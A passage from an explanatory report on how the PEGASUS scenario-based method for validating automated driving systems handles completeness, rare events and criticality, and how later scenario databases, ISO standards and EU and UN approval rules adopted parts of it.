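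All of this depends on the ontology matching the world. Speh and colleagues warn that an ontology that is incomplete, or that describes relations that do not exist, undermines the claims built on it. Suppose an ontology classifies every obstacle as detectable by radar. The ADS may pass ten thousand obstacle scenarios generated from it, but none will contain a wooden board, which the radar may miss. A reasoner won't catch the mistake, because an ontology without wooden objects can still be consistent.

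Checking the ontology against knowledge of the system should catch some of these errors, because a radar engineer would probably ask about wood. But Speh and colleagues admit that such checks fail when people are unaware of a situation, and they call for exploration to find those situations. They also see a conflict with ISO 26262, the safety standard for car electronics. Under the standard, engineers should have a sufficiently complete description of a function before they design its safety measures, but the open world keeps changing and has countless aspects.

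An ontology has a class for pedestrians but none for the combination of pixels that makes a neural network overlook one. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) points out that a rare case for a network can be a whole traffic situation or just a change in one patch of an image. It argues that nobody can anticipate all rare cases, especially at the pixel level.

A defender of the ontology can answer that it only has to name physical causes, such as low sun or unusual clothing, that lead to such errors, and that a simulator can then vary them. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026), the safety engineer Philip Koopman describes an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had not included rain or roadworks. Yellow raincoats are easy to add to an ontology, but someone first has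 to suspect that the colour matters.

The successor project VVM tried to work out how much engineers can know in advance. *Advances on the Criticality Analysis for Automated Driving Systems* (Neurohr, Westhofen et al., 2023) distinguishes an idealised sensor from a real one. An ideal camera captures all the light within its field of view without error, so engineers can deduce what it will miss, such as a cyclist behind a van, before building it. They can discover the errors of a real camera and its software only by observing that product, so the vocabulary for such errors has to grow along with the system.

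### Dangers with no challenger

The premise about scenario types is strongest where geometry supports it. Another vehicle can hit the subject vehicle only at the front, the rear or a side, so recording more traffic will not reveal a fourth possibility. However, Weber and colleagues' types describe how another vehicle becomes dangerous, so they leave out automation risks, which begin with the subject vehicle itself.

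For example, the highway chauffeur is driving at 120 km/h with a clear road ahead and a car following 30 metres behind at the same speed. The chauffeur's radar picks up a reflection from the crash barrier, the software classifies this as a stationary vehicle, and the chauffeur brakes as hard as it can. If the driver behind needs one second to react, that car travels 33 metres before it starts to brake. If both cars brake equally hard, it hits the chauffeur. The catalogue includes this kind of crash as type I, a rear-ender, but nothing in the traffic would lead a tester to run the scenario. Testers cannot find it in accident records either, because human drivers do not brake for radar reflections.

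PEGASUS engineers developed a method for finding such hazards that starts with the ADS instead of the traffic.

1. They draw a diagram of the system's functions and the information that passes between them.
2. They go through combinations of basic scenarios and manoeuvres with a list of 22 keywords, such as "too late", "too few" and "provided in inappropriate context", and ask how the car could behave wrongly. They apply the same keywords to the inputs, calculations and outputs of each function.
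3. They trace each hazard back to its causes in a fault tree, a diagram of how faults combine. Unlike an ordinary fault tree, it includes conditions outside the car that allow a fault to spread.
4. They describe these conditions in the terms of a model of the environment and put them in order of time, which gives a scenario to test.

One result for the chauffeur combines fog, which weakens the lidar (a laser scanner), with a tunnel, where poor light weakens the cameras. A slower car then moves in from the left, where the front radar cannot detect it. Each sensor could make up for another's failure, but here all of them work poorly at once.

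The method also estimates how often a hazard occurs. Engineers multiply the exposure *e* of each condition by the probability *μ* that the condition causes an error, and then multiply the results together:

P(hazard from a set of conditions) ≤ μ₁e₁ × μ₂e₂ × …

Suppose the car meets fog in 1 per cent of its driving hours and enters tunnels in 2 per cent. If the lidar fails one time in ten in fog and the cameras fail one time in twenty in tunnels, the product of the four figures is one in a million. The method treats this as an upper limit, but that is valid only if fog and tunnels are independent. Mountain motorways may well have more of both. If the car enters tunnels in 6 per cent of its foggy hours instead of 2, the true figure is three times the limit.

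A keyword list makes it harder to forget something, but the people using it still have to think of the answers. Speh and colleagues say that the scenario database helps find unknown triggers only indirectly, when a randomly chosen or varied scenario happens to set one off. They consider it far more useful for describing triggers that engineers have already found.

When Bosch defined test cases, it also left out misuse and the handover between system and driver, and it reports that PEGASUS did not pursue these cases further. Mode confusion, the project's own example of an automation risk, falls mainly among these excluded cases.

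### A hundred thousand rare surprises

Recordings can give good estimates of common values, such as the usual gap in a cut-in. The premise about distributions runs into difficulty with events so rare that the recordings contain none. Koopman (2018) illustrates this with two imaginary worlds. In both, a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and its developers test it for a billion miles and fix every problem they see.

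| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between surprises of one kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Kinds seen during the test | Practically all, about ten times each | About 1,000, or 1 per cent |
| Distance between surprises before the fixes | 1 million miles | 1 million miles |
| Distance between surprises after the fixes | None left, if every fix works | 1.01 million miles |

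Developers can fix a thousand problems and make the car hardly any safer if the distribution of risk has a heavy tail, meaning that individually negligible events add up to a large share of the total risk. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) attributes this problem to the rarity of dangerous events combined with the huge number of variables that describe a driving environment.

Koopman puts a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" in his slides, and the two worlds are illustrations rather than measurements. Developers could find out which world they are in by using the Good–Turing estimate, which would put the chance that the next surprise is of a new kind at about 99 per cent in the second world and almost zero in the first. But to get that estimate they would have to drive the billion miles that scenario testing was meant to avoid.

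A better reply is that the table assumes each fix removes only one kind of surprise. If each fix also removed 49 related kinds, a thousand fixes would eliminate half of the 100,000, and the distance between surprises would double. Koopman accepts in his blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that generalising from road data to classes of unusual situations will help. An ontology is a tool for doing that. Much of the dispute is therefore about how far a fix generalises, which depends on the driving software as much as on the scenario database.

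Finding faults, unlike estimating risk, does not require accurate distributions. Speh and colleagues note that under ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without a technical fault, engineers leave out exposure when they first look for risks, so that they cannot dismiss a situation for being rare.

### One scenario for a whole class

No one can test ten billion traffic-jam scenarios, so every practical method lets some scenarios stand for others. PEGASUS did this partly by function, on the reasoning that a car that has passed separate tests of each function should also manage scenarios that combine them. Engineers test most machines this way, and it often works.

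Association can fail when conditions combine. The chauffeur may pass a cut-in test in fog because its cameras still work, and another in a tunnel because its lidar still works, but these results are little evidence of how it would handle a cut-in at a tunnel entrance in fog. Speh and colleagues name combined functions as the main difficulty with association, and suggest tracing the chain of effects through the system to find the combinations that matter.

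Their remedy for selection takes less extra work, because testers already vary the selected scenarios to check whether the car's behaviour is robust. Testers can use the rejected scenarios as the variations. If the car fails one, they learn that it has a fault and that the scenarios did not belong in the same class.

How much this helps depends on how many scenarios they run. The arithmetic is the same as for rare scenario types. If the car fails 1 per cent of the scenarios in a class, about 300 runs give a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. At a failure rate of one in a million, the same chance requires about three million runs.

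### Harmless situations that turn dangerous

Without some measure of criticality, engineers would have too much uneventful driving to analyze. But Speh and colleagues point out that such a filter can only weaken the evidence, because it cannot add a critical situation that nobody collected. The filter may overlook a dangerous case, which then goes unused as evidence, or label a harmless case dangerous, so that the car is credited with handling a danger that didn't exist.

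Their more serious finding is that engineers must not use criticality to choose scenarios for automation risks. In the radar reflection example, the road ahead is clear and the car behind is keeping pace, so time-to-collision has no finite value in either direction, and a filter based on it would discard the recording. The situation becomes critical only when the chauffeur brakes, and nobody can predict that without already knowing about the fault. Speh and colleagues also exclude association, because nobody knows beforehand which function will fail.

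Under that rule, engineers keep the harmless-looking recordings but have no way to choose among them. They have to use hazard analysis to identify which clear road has a crash barrier that might be a hazard. Speh and colleagues propose a good test for such candidates, in which engineers run the new scenario on a system known to have a certain automation risk. If the fault does not appear, the scenario is useless as a test for that risk, however well another car performs in it.

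Criticality measures can also be unreliable for ordinary traffic. Neurohr and colleagues report a small study by Fehnker, who rated versions of three logical scenarios by personal impression and compared the ratings with a measure called PCI. The comparison gave a usable threshold between critical and uncritical for only one of the three. One person's impressions are a weak standard, so this does not show that PCI is a bad measure, but it does mean that a threshold that works for one logical scenario may not work for another.

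### A finite list of causes

To achieve completeness, VVM's researchers wanted to list the causes of danger instead of listing scenarios. In *Criticality Analysis for the Verification and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues propose reducing the infinite variety of traffic to a finite, manageable set of such causes and explanations.

These causes are the criticality phenomena that the A.U.T.O. ontology detects in recordings. Researchers take a candidate, such as a slippery road, from experts or data and check whether it is associated with higher criticality. If it is, they draw a diagram of how it arises and how it leads to danger. For the slippery road, the diagram includes the weather, the road surface, the tyres and the car's planned braking. The researchers test the diagram against data, then improve or discard it. The process ends when new data contain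 no more strong associations that the list doesn't explain.

Neurohr (2021) assumes that the number of relevant phenomena is limited, which makes the list of them finite, and that each one leaves traces in a growing body of data, which makes the list complete. In *Next development step for safety assessment of L4/5 vehicles within PEGASUS-Family*, Galbas (2020) defends the first assumption. He argues that people drive safely after limited practice because they transfer learned patterns to new situations, so there cannot be infinitely many patterns to learn.

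This clever argument shows at most that the list is finite for humans. An automated car may need many patterns that people never learn, such as those for radar reflections, and it may be worse than people at transferring patterns to new situations.

The evidence from accidents has a similar limit. VVM's experts listed 166 candidate phenomena, and researchers found 116 of them in a German database of reconstructed accidents. The researchers give the number of accidents as 15,417, but their chart and percentages cover only 12,997. Of these, 94 (0.7 per cent) contained none of the phenomena. Neurohr (2021), in *Workshop Discussion*, suggests that these accidents may be irrelevant to automated vehicles or that the list may be incomplete.

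Vague entries make the 0.7 per cent easy to achieve. The phenomena include "intersection" and "strong braking", and a city crash that involves neither must be fairly unusual. Strong braking is also often a response to danger rather than its cause, so an accident can match the list even if the list doesn't include what caused it.

Even a perfect list of causes would produce too many scenarios to manage. About 55 per cent of the accidents involved between four and seven phenomena, and a few involved sixteen or seventeen. The 116 phenomena can form 160 million different sets of five, so thirteen thousand accidents can contain only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations. The causal diagrams might show that most combinations are no more dangerous than the individual phenomena in them, so engineers could skip those combinations. But someone must first draw and test the diagrams, which takes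 far more data than counting phenomena.

In their 2023 report, Neurohr and colleagues claim only saturation and no longer promise completeness. They expect that new vehicles or traffic laws may bring unknown phenomena. They also acknowledge that the accident database leaves out near misses and situations that people handle easily but an automated car may not. Saturation in that database is good evidence that researchers understand why humans crash in German cities, but much weaker evidence about automated cars.

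### The case for a structured method

The defenders of PEGASUS do not need to show that every premise is true. Pütz and colleagues argue that it makes more sense to build completeness checks into an effective method than to prove completeness by mileage. Koopman's second world, in which a billion miles of driving reveal only 1 per cent of the surprises, supports their argument. An outsider can also read a written list and point out that nobody has considered wooden objects, which would be impossible with only a mileage figure.

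The project also did not present its tests as sufficient on their own. Steininger, who ruled out valid statistical proof before market launch, wanted manufacturers to prove their systems further in the field and keep improving them. Koopman, whose position is fairly close to this, writes that the question is whether developers can catch enough rare events to make the remaining risk acceptable, not whether they can catch all of them. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) likewise treats gaps in the requirements as inevitable and calls for manufacturers to manage them throughout a vehicle's life.

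They differ more on how close the industry is. Koopman thinks catching enough rare events is easily a decade away, if it is possible at all, and that robotaxis will depend on remote human assistants until then. Remote assistance works only if the car can detect when it needs help, and machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in situations they have not been trained for. Similarly, the highway chauffeur can hand control to its driver at the edge of its ODD only if it detects that it has reached that edge.

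### Two incidents

Koopman (2024) asks whether losses from "rare" events should be acceptable, and mentions an October 2023 crash in San Francisco. A human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which braked, hit her and stopped. The taxi then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. Cruise recalled 950 cars. It explained that the software had misclassified the impact as a side collision and was programmed to move out of traffic after such a collision.

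PEGASUS never tested this car and did not cover city streets, so the crash can only show where an argument like PEGASUS's would have failed. The six layers can describe the physical events, including both cars and a pedestrian, even one lying under a car, but not the software's incorrect assessment of the collision.

The premise about scenario types fails most clearly. Weber and colleagues' types end with a collision, but the taxi began dragging the pedestrian after one. A tester who had included the pedestrian would probably have recorded a failed test at impact and stopped the simulation. A criticality filter would not have helped either, because once the taxi had stopped, it was not approaching anything.

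The PEGASUS hazard method might have done better. Its list of basic manoeuvres includes a safe stop, and one of its keywords is "provided in inappropriate context". Combining them raises the question of when it would be dangerous for a car to pull over after a crash. The right answer is easy to give in hindsight, and nobody can say whether a workshop would have thought of it in 2022.

The second case is a school bus with its stop sign extended, for which American drivers must generally stop. Koopman cites a March 2026 *Wired* report about a school district that tried, without success, to help train Waymo's robotaxis to do this. Any sensible vocabulary includes buses, stop signs and children, and they appear together every school morning. But the meaning of the sign changes with its position, since it applies only when it is extended from the bus.

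Here the premise about representative scenarios is the most likely to have failed, since training on some school buses did not carry over reliably to others. Koopman suspects that the cause is end-to-end learning, in which one trained model handles most of the steps from camera image to steering and engineers struggle to correct any single bad behavior. Criticality measures would also have missed many of the violations, because a taxi that passes a stopped bus when no child is near does not come close to hitting anyone. Everyone involved knew that the taxis had to stop for school buses, and the taxis still failed to do so after the extra training, so the list of scenarios was not the problem.

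## How have later databases, standards and approval rules used the approach?

Since PEGASUS ended, engineers have extended the six-layer model and the database to city traffic, and the authorities that approve automated cars now check how manufacturers use scenarios in testing. But the approval rules do not require the six-layer model or a scenario database.

Many later papers mention PEGASUS only as background, which doesn't show that anybody used it. A data format arranged by the six layers is much better evidence of use.

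### From the motorway to the junction

Two German projects, VVM and SET Level, continued the work for Levels 4 and 5 in city traffic. A Level 4 system drives only within its ODD and must bring the car to a safe stop by itself if it cannot continue. A Level 5 system would drive wherever a human can. VVM worked on methods and the safety argument, while SET Level worked on simulation tools.

The edge of the ODD is harder to test for a Level 4 car because the car can't prompt a driver to take over, as the highway chauffeur would. It has to stop somewhere instead, so testers also need scenarios for the stop.

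The VVM project kept the six layers in a revised form and looked for causes of danger instead of trying to list every scenario. The nine challenger types were harder to keep because they cover only vehicles travelling in the same direction. In 2023 Weber and others at Aachen proposed base scenarios for city traffic. Each describes how two road users relate over a period of time, for example a car following a cyclist.

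Base scenarios do not have to be dangerous, so a database of them also includes situations that the challenger rule would discard, such as a car following harmlessly behind.

### How scenario.center makes junctions comparable

The same few quantities describe a cut-in on any motorway, because the lanes run side by side. Junctions differ in how many roads meet, at what angles, and which paths cross. If each junction's scenarios use different quantities, engineers can't pool values from different junctions. The Aachen database scenario.center avoids this by describing all scenarios of one type with the same set of quantities (a common parameter space), wherever they were recorded.

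Schuldes and colleagues describe a process that first converts each recording into the OMEGA format, whose structure follows the six-layer model. Software then finds the junctions and roundabouts on the map, and calculates each junction's centre, the area where paths cross and the angles of the roads leading in. It also splits and joins lane sections, so that two maps of the same street give the same lanes even if their makers labelled them differently. Finally, it describes every road user's position relative to a lane instead of by map coordinates.

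The software next takes the viewpoint of one vehicle and divides its drive into sections according to the road layout. Each section, such as the crossing of one junction, is called an enveloping scenario. Within each section, the software detects base scenarios. It also detects events, which are single moments such as a pedestrian first coming into view.

A few descriptions together determine the type of a base scenario. They include where the other road user is (on the same road or oncoming, for example), what the subject vehicle is doing, and whether it is following the other road user or catching up. A car driving straight on and catching up with a cyclist on the same road is therefore the same type of scenario at every junction.

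Suppose a database holds 300 left turns across oncoming traffic at a junction where the roads meet at right angles, and 200 at one where they meet at 70 degrees. If these were treated as two logical scenarios, each would have its own distribution. In a common parameter space, they form one distribution with 500 examples, and the angle is recorded for each. If 1 per cent of such turns involve an unusually short gap, the chance of recording at least one is 87 per cent with 200 examples and over 99 per cent with 500.

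Pooling can also mix traffic that should be kept separate. Schuldes and colleagues processed the inD drone recordings, which contain 13,499 paths at four junctions. They obtained 7,538 enveloping scenarios and 59,253 base scenarios, about eight for each crossing. Close encounters were rarer at the one junction with a speed limit of 30 km/h than at the others, where the limit was 50 km/h. A tester interested in 50 km/h roads has to exclude the 30 km/h junction before using the distribution. The base scenarios also come from only four road layouts, so they contain very little information about the effect of the angle.

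Drivers entered the junctions more slowly when they were about to come into conflict with another road user. Schuldes and colleagues explain that people usually notice a potential conflict early and adapt. An automated car that fails to notice may arrive faster than almost any human in the recorded conflicts, so testers who draw entry speeds only from those conflicts would miss this case.

The database offers three ways to turn a recording into a simulation. An exact replay repeats every recorded movement, so if the tested car brakes where the recorded one did not, the car behind may run into it. In an advanced replay, a driver model takes over when a conflict like this arises, which partly addresses the objection that replayed drivers cannot react. The third way draws new values from the distributions and uses assumed causal relationships to decide which quantities depend on each other.

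Schuldes and colleagues tried some of the generated scenarios on an adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car's distance from the one ahead. The cruise control came closer to collisions than the recorded drivers had. The trial shows that the files run in a simulator and can reveal a difference in driving style, but it was only a demonstration with a simple system.

They are more cautious about completeness than Pütz and colleagues were in 2017. They think engineers can argue that the scenario concept is complete for one particular use, but not for a whole database whose uses nobody knows yet.

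### Four databases compared

Other countries built their own databases. The table follows a 2024 comparison by Schuldes and colleagues, who chose features that their own database has. The other three databases may have gained functions since then.

| | scenario.center (Germany) | Safety Pool (Britain) | SAKURA (Japan) | ADScene (France) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of scenarios | Recorded traffic, processed automatically | Scenarios shared by users, and extraction from recordings | Catalogue drawn from consumer crash-avoidance tests and ISO 34502, with values from recordings | Defined set of logical scenarios, with values from recordings |
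| Description scheme | Six layers and base scenarios | Its own scenario language, with searchable tags | Predefined scenario types | Predefined logical scenarios with parameters |
| Road types | Motorway and city | Motorway and city | Motorway | Motorway |
| Access | Public demonstration | Incentives for sharing, no public demonstration | No public demonstration | No public demonstration |
| Status in 2024 | Working, shown with inD | Working, exports to simulators | Working, takes test results back in | Working, automatic export to simulators under development |

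Only scenario.center documents using the six layers as its structure. The others share the broader PEGASUS idea of storing scenarios with parameters, and SAKURA and ADScene also estimate those parameters' distributions from recordings. This similarity does not prove that their builders took the idea from PEGASUS, although Schuldes and colleagues credit the project with popularizing scenario databases.

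SAKURA's catalogue clearly shows which required test a scenario belongs to. But Schuldes and colleagues object that such a catalogue has no direct link to an ODD, so engineers can't readily tell which part of the ODD it covers. Safety Pool's tags provide that link, but the database cannot combine two different left-turn scenarios into one distribution.

European research projects tried to bring these efforts together. HEADSTART drew up a common testing method. Hi-Drive is documented as using the layers in its tags, but to evaluate a trial rather than to approve a car. SUNRISE, which received funding from the EU's Horizon Europe programme, worked on software to connect existing databases so that a user could draw on all of them.

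Searching connected databases together can turn up more scenarios, but the databases may define a cut-in differently or contain the same recording. Estimating exposure from their combined data therefore requires agreed definitions and a way to remove duplicates.

### What the standards took over

ASAM's file formats are the most practical link between these projects, since all four databases export to OpenSCENARIO or were preparing to. The format works less well in cities than on motorways. Schuldes and colleagues report that many simulators support only part of it and interpret some commands differently, and they would like more ways to trigger sideways movements at junctions. A database therefore has to keep its scenarios simple if its files are to run on every simulator.

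ASAM also has OpenXOntology, a shared vocabulary for its standards, and OpenODD, a format for describing ODDs. Felske, Redenius and colleagues (2025) explain in *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* that OpenODD builds on that vocabulary and sorts an ODD into scenery, environment and dynamic objects. Scenery corresponds roughly to layers 1 to 3, dynamic objects to layer 4 and environment to layer 5. Digital information has no main category of its own.

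OpenODD also requires engineers to choose how to treat conditions that the description leaves out. Restrictive mode places them outside the ODD, while permissive mode places them inside. If an ODD lists rain and fog but not hail, a car under the restrictive mode must recognise hail and stop driving in it. Under the permissive mode, the car must drive through hail, and somebody has to test that it can. Neither mode reveals that the engineers forgot hail, but both make clear whether the ODD includes it.

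The international standards ISO 34501 to 34505 cover, in order, vocabulary, a framework for evaluating safety, the description of ODDs, the sorting of scenarios into categories, and the step from scenarios to test cases. Most of this parallels PEGASUS, and the six layers are one way to describe a scenario's contents. ISO 34502, the evaluation framework, instead groups conditions by the part of the driving task they disturb: perceiving the surroundings, judging the traffic, or controlling the vehicle.

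| Condition | Place in the six layers | Division in ISO 34502 |
|---|---|---|
| A van pulls out ahead | Layer 4 | Traffic |
| Rain hides a car from the camera | Layer 5 | Perception |
| Rain makes the road slippery | Layer 5 | Vehicle control |
| A crash barrier produces a false radar echo | Barrier in layer 2, echo nowhere | Perception |
| Dirt covers a sensor | Nowhere | Perception |

The six layers are better for storing and counting scenarios, because rain always goes in the same layer, however it affects the car. The ISO division is better for finding faults, because it leads engineers to look for things that could cause radar errors even when nothing in the traffic looks dangerous, and it can also cover dirt on a sensor. Engineers can use both by searching for disturbances with the ISO division and recording the resulting scenarios in the six layers.

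The ISO framework applies only to motorways and similar limited-access roads. The British edition, BSI's *Road vehicles. Test scenarios for automated driving systems*, excludes misuse, cybersecurity and the human-machine interface. It therefore doesn't cover mode confusion, much as Bosch's test cases in PEGASUS didn't.

### UN Regulation 157 and the careful driver

No international rules covered systems like Audi's traffic-jam pilot when it was waiting for approval. UN Regulation 157 later introduced rules for Level 3 automated lane keeping systems. It entered into force on 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty register.

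An annex to the regulation, as published by UNECE (the UN's economic commission for Europe), gives guidance on three critical scenarios: another vehicle cuts in, the vehicle ahead cuts out, or the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. In Weber and colleagues' scheme, these belong to types A, B and C, the three in which the front of the subject vehicle hits something. The annex includes no scenarios that match the scheme's six types of side and rear impact.

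The system must avoid a collision if a competent and careful human driver could. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* describes the two models used to decide which collisions are preventable. In the simpler model, the driver notices a cut-in once the other car is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or 7.6 m/s².

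In the cut-in that the Golf recorded, with a closing speed of 8 m/s, the model driver needs a gap of about 16 metres to avoid a crash. The gap shrinks by 9.2 metres before braking starts, 4.3 metres while the braking builds up, and 2.2 metres at full braking. A system that reacts after one second and brakes at 8 m/s² needs only 12 metres. If that system crashed when the gap was 14 metres, it would still be within the guidance, because the model driver would have crashed too.

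The other model represents a driver who anticipates. It compares the gap with a safe distance, at which comfortable braking is enough, and an unsafe distance, at which even hard braking is not enough. Between these distances, the estimated risk rises from 0 to 1 as the gap shrinks, and the driver brakes in proportion to that risk. This favours the early, gentle reaction that Weber and colleagues wanted tests to allow for.

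Beyond the three scenarios, the manufacturer must explain how it identified the relevant scenarios and chose among them. The authority makes spot checks and judges whether the testing plans are robust. The regulation gives "reasonable coverage" of the chosen scenarios as an example of robustness. Authorities may set minimum values for coverage, but the regulation itself sets none. The regulation does not require a scenario database or a proof of completeness, and simulation cannot replace the prescribed physical tests.

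### The European rules for driverless vehicles

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) applies to vehicles without a driver on duty. It covers shuttles and delivery vehicles in a set area, journeys between fixed points, and automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself. The regulation is closer to PEGASUS than UN Regulation 157 is. It uses the functional, logical and concrete levels, and directs manufacturers to derive scenarios from both data and expert knowledge. It divides scenarios into nominal, critical and failure scenarios instead of using the six layers.

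Manufacturers must add scenarios to those in the regulation to cover reasonably foreseeable critical situations in the ODD, and must document how they did so. They must also support their parameter values with evidence, such as recordings or accident data. But they should not limit the values for critical scenarios to those "already observed in documented data bases". For example, a manufacturer could not leave out cut-ins at less than five metres just because it had never recorded one.

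One clause comes close to requiring completeness. The manufacturer must demonstrate, "to the satisfaction of the type-approval authority", that the vehicle remains safely under control in every untested condition that may occur in the ODD. No list of tests could prove this for every condition. Because the authority must be satisfied, the clause's strictness depends in practice on the assessors, who otherwise use spot checks.

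The regulation also requires two comparisons with human drivers, one for the overall risk and one for each safety-relevant scenario. This avoids having to convert a pass rate over scenarios into accidents over a distance, which the PEGASUS partners found impossible. But the comparison by scenario means little for automation risks, such as misreading a radar echo, because there is no human crash rate to compare them with.

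These rules at first limited each approved vehicle type to 1,500 registrations per year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) made unlimited numbers possible for valet parking. It sets a maximum speed of 30 km/h and lists test scenarios. For example, testers place a small object in the car's path behind a curve, on a ramp and in the middle of a parking space.

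The valet system must avoid colliding with anything that cuts in, crosses or stands in its path, which is a stricter requirement than matching a careful human driver. However, the manufacturer specifies the size of the test object, which represents the smallest vulnerable road user the system can detect. An assessor therefore has to question whether that size is small enough, as well as watch the test. If the object represents a six-year-old, the car could pass at every test position and still fail to detect a crawling toddler.

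### The global rules of 2026

The UN's vehicle forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It adopted two texts with similar content because countries approve cars in different ways. The UN Regulation is for countries where an authority approves each vehicle type, and the Global Technical Regulation is for countries with other systems, such as the United States.

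The UN Regulation was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified its members of the draft, provisionally numbered 185, on 30 July. The draft counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months, so the regulation could enter into force at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

Japan's representative told the forum that the new rules rely more on safety management, a safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page from a service that tracks vehicle rules. A safety case is the manufacturer's structured argument, with evidence, that its system is safe enough. This approach resembles the fifth element of the PEGASUS method more than it resembles the database. The rules also give legal weight to in-service monitoring, which Steininger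 and Continental Teves had considered necessary.

Scenarios remain part of the evidence. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), assessors will check whether the manufacturer's scenario analysis covers reasonably foreseeable conditions. This is a weaker requirement than complete coverage, since it excuses a manufacturer for missing a danger that nobody could reasonably have expected. After an accident, people could still dispute whether the danger was foreseeable. The yellow clothing that confused an early perception system was surprising at the time, but a manufacturer could hardly call it unforeseeable now.

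Documents listed by GlobalAutoRegs show that France presented ADScene to UN experts in January 2024 and proposed coordinating the scenario libraries, and that the experts also had a paper on a common UNECE catalogue. Published accounts of the 2026 rules describe an audit of the manufacturer's own scenarios, not a compulsory catalogue or database.

Draft guidance for the new rules would let assessors vary the starting conditions and parameter ranges of scenarios that the manufacturer has already tested. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, this is meant to check that the manufacturer's evidence is representative. Bosch's engineers had proposed much the same remedy for PEGASUS, which was to run rejected scenarios as variations. The check works best if the manufacturer cannot predict the variations, because otherwise it could tune the system to them.

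*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the international motoring federation FIA, welcomes the rules as the beginning of a framework and not a "definitive validation" of the technology. That seems right, especially as experts were still revising the guidance in 2026.

### What is known about approved motorway systems

In December 2021, Germany's motor transport authority granted the first approval under UN Regulation 157 to Drive Pilot, Mercedes-Benz's Level 3 system (Mercedes-Benz, 2021). Three years later it approved an updated version for speeds up to 95 km/h, according to Autocar Professional's *Mercedes-Benz approved for 95kph Level 3 autonomous driving in Germany* (2024).

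These announcements show that the authority accepted the evidence, but not how many scenarios Mercedes-Benz tested, where they came from or how the company measured coverage. UN Regulation 157 allows manufacturers to keep such details from the public. The authority receives a formal set of documents, while the manufacturer keeps the detailed safety analysis, which is confidential but which inspectors may examine on site.

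Daimler, then the parent company of Mercedes-Benz, was a partner in PEGASUS, so its engineers very probably used some of what they had learned there. But that partnership is not evidence that the PEGASUS database or six-layer model played any part in an approval. An aim of PEGASUS was to let readers of a safety argument trace each claim to its evidence, but an outsider cannot check whether the tests included, for example, a cut-in at a foggy tunnel entrance.

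### A seventh layer for farm machinery

Outside road traffic, Felske and colleagues have adapted the model for autonomous farm machines. Two of them work for a subsidiary of CLAAS, which makes combine harvesters. In a field, the machine's speed, path and timing depend on the job it is doing, such as threshing or sowing, so the adapted model has a seventh layer for the working process.

In their framework, engineers describe the machine's ODD and separately use the seven layers to derive logical scenarios. They then compare the two and correct them until they match. For instance, if a scenario contains wet clay but the ODD does not mention soil moisture, the engineers have to change one or the other.

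Felske and colleagues apply the PEGASUS layers rather than just citing them, but so far they have demonstrated this only on examples they constructed. The comparison can find only what appears in at least one of the two descriptions. If the same engineers write both and nobody thinks of a fawn lying in tall grass, the comparison will miss it.
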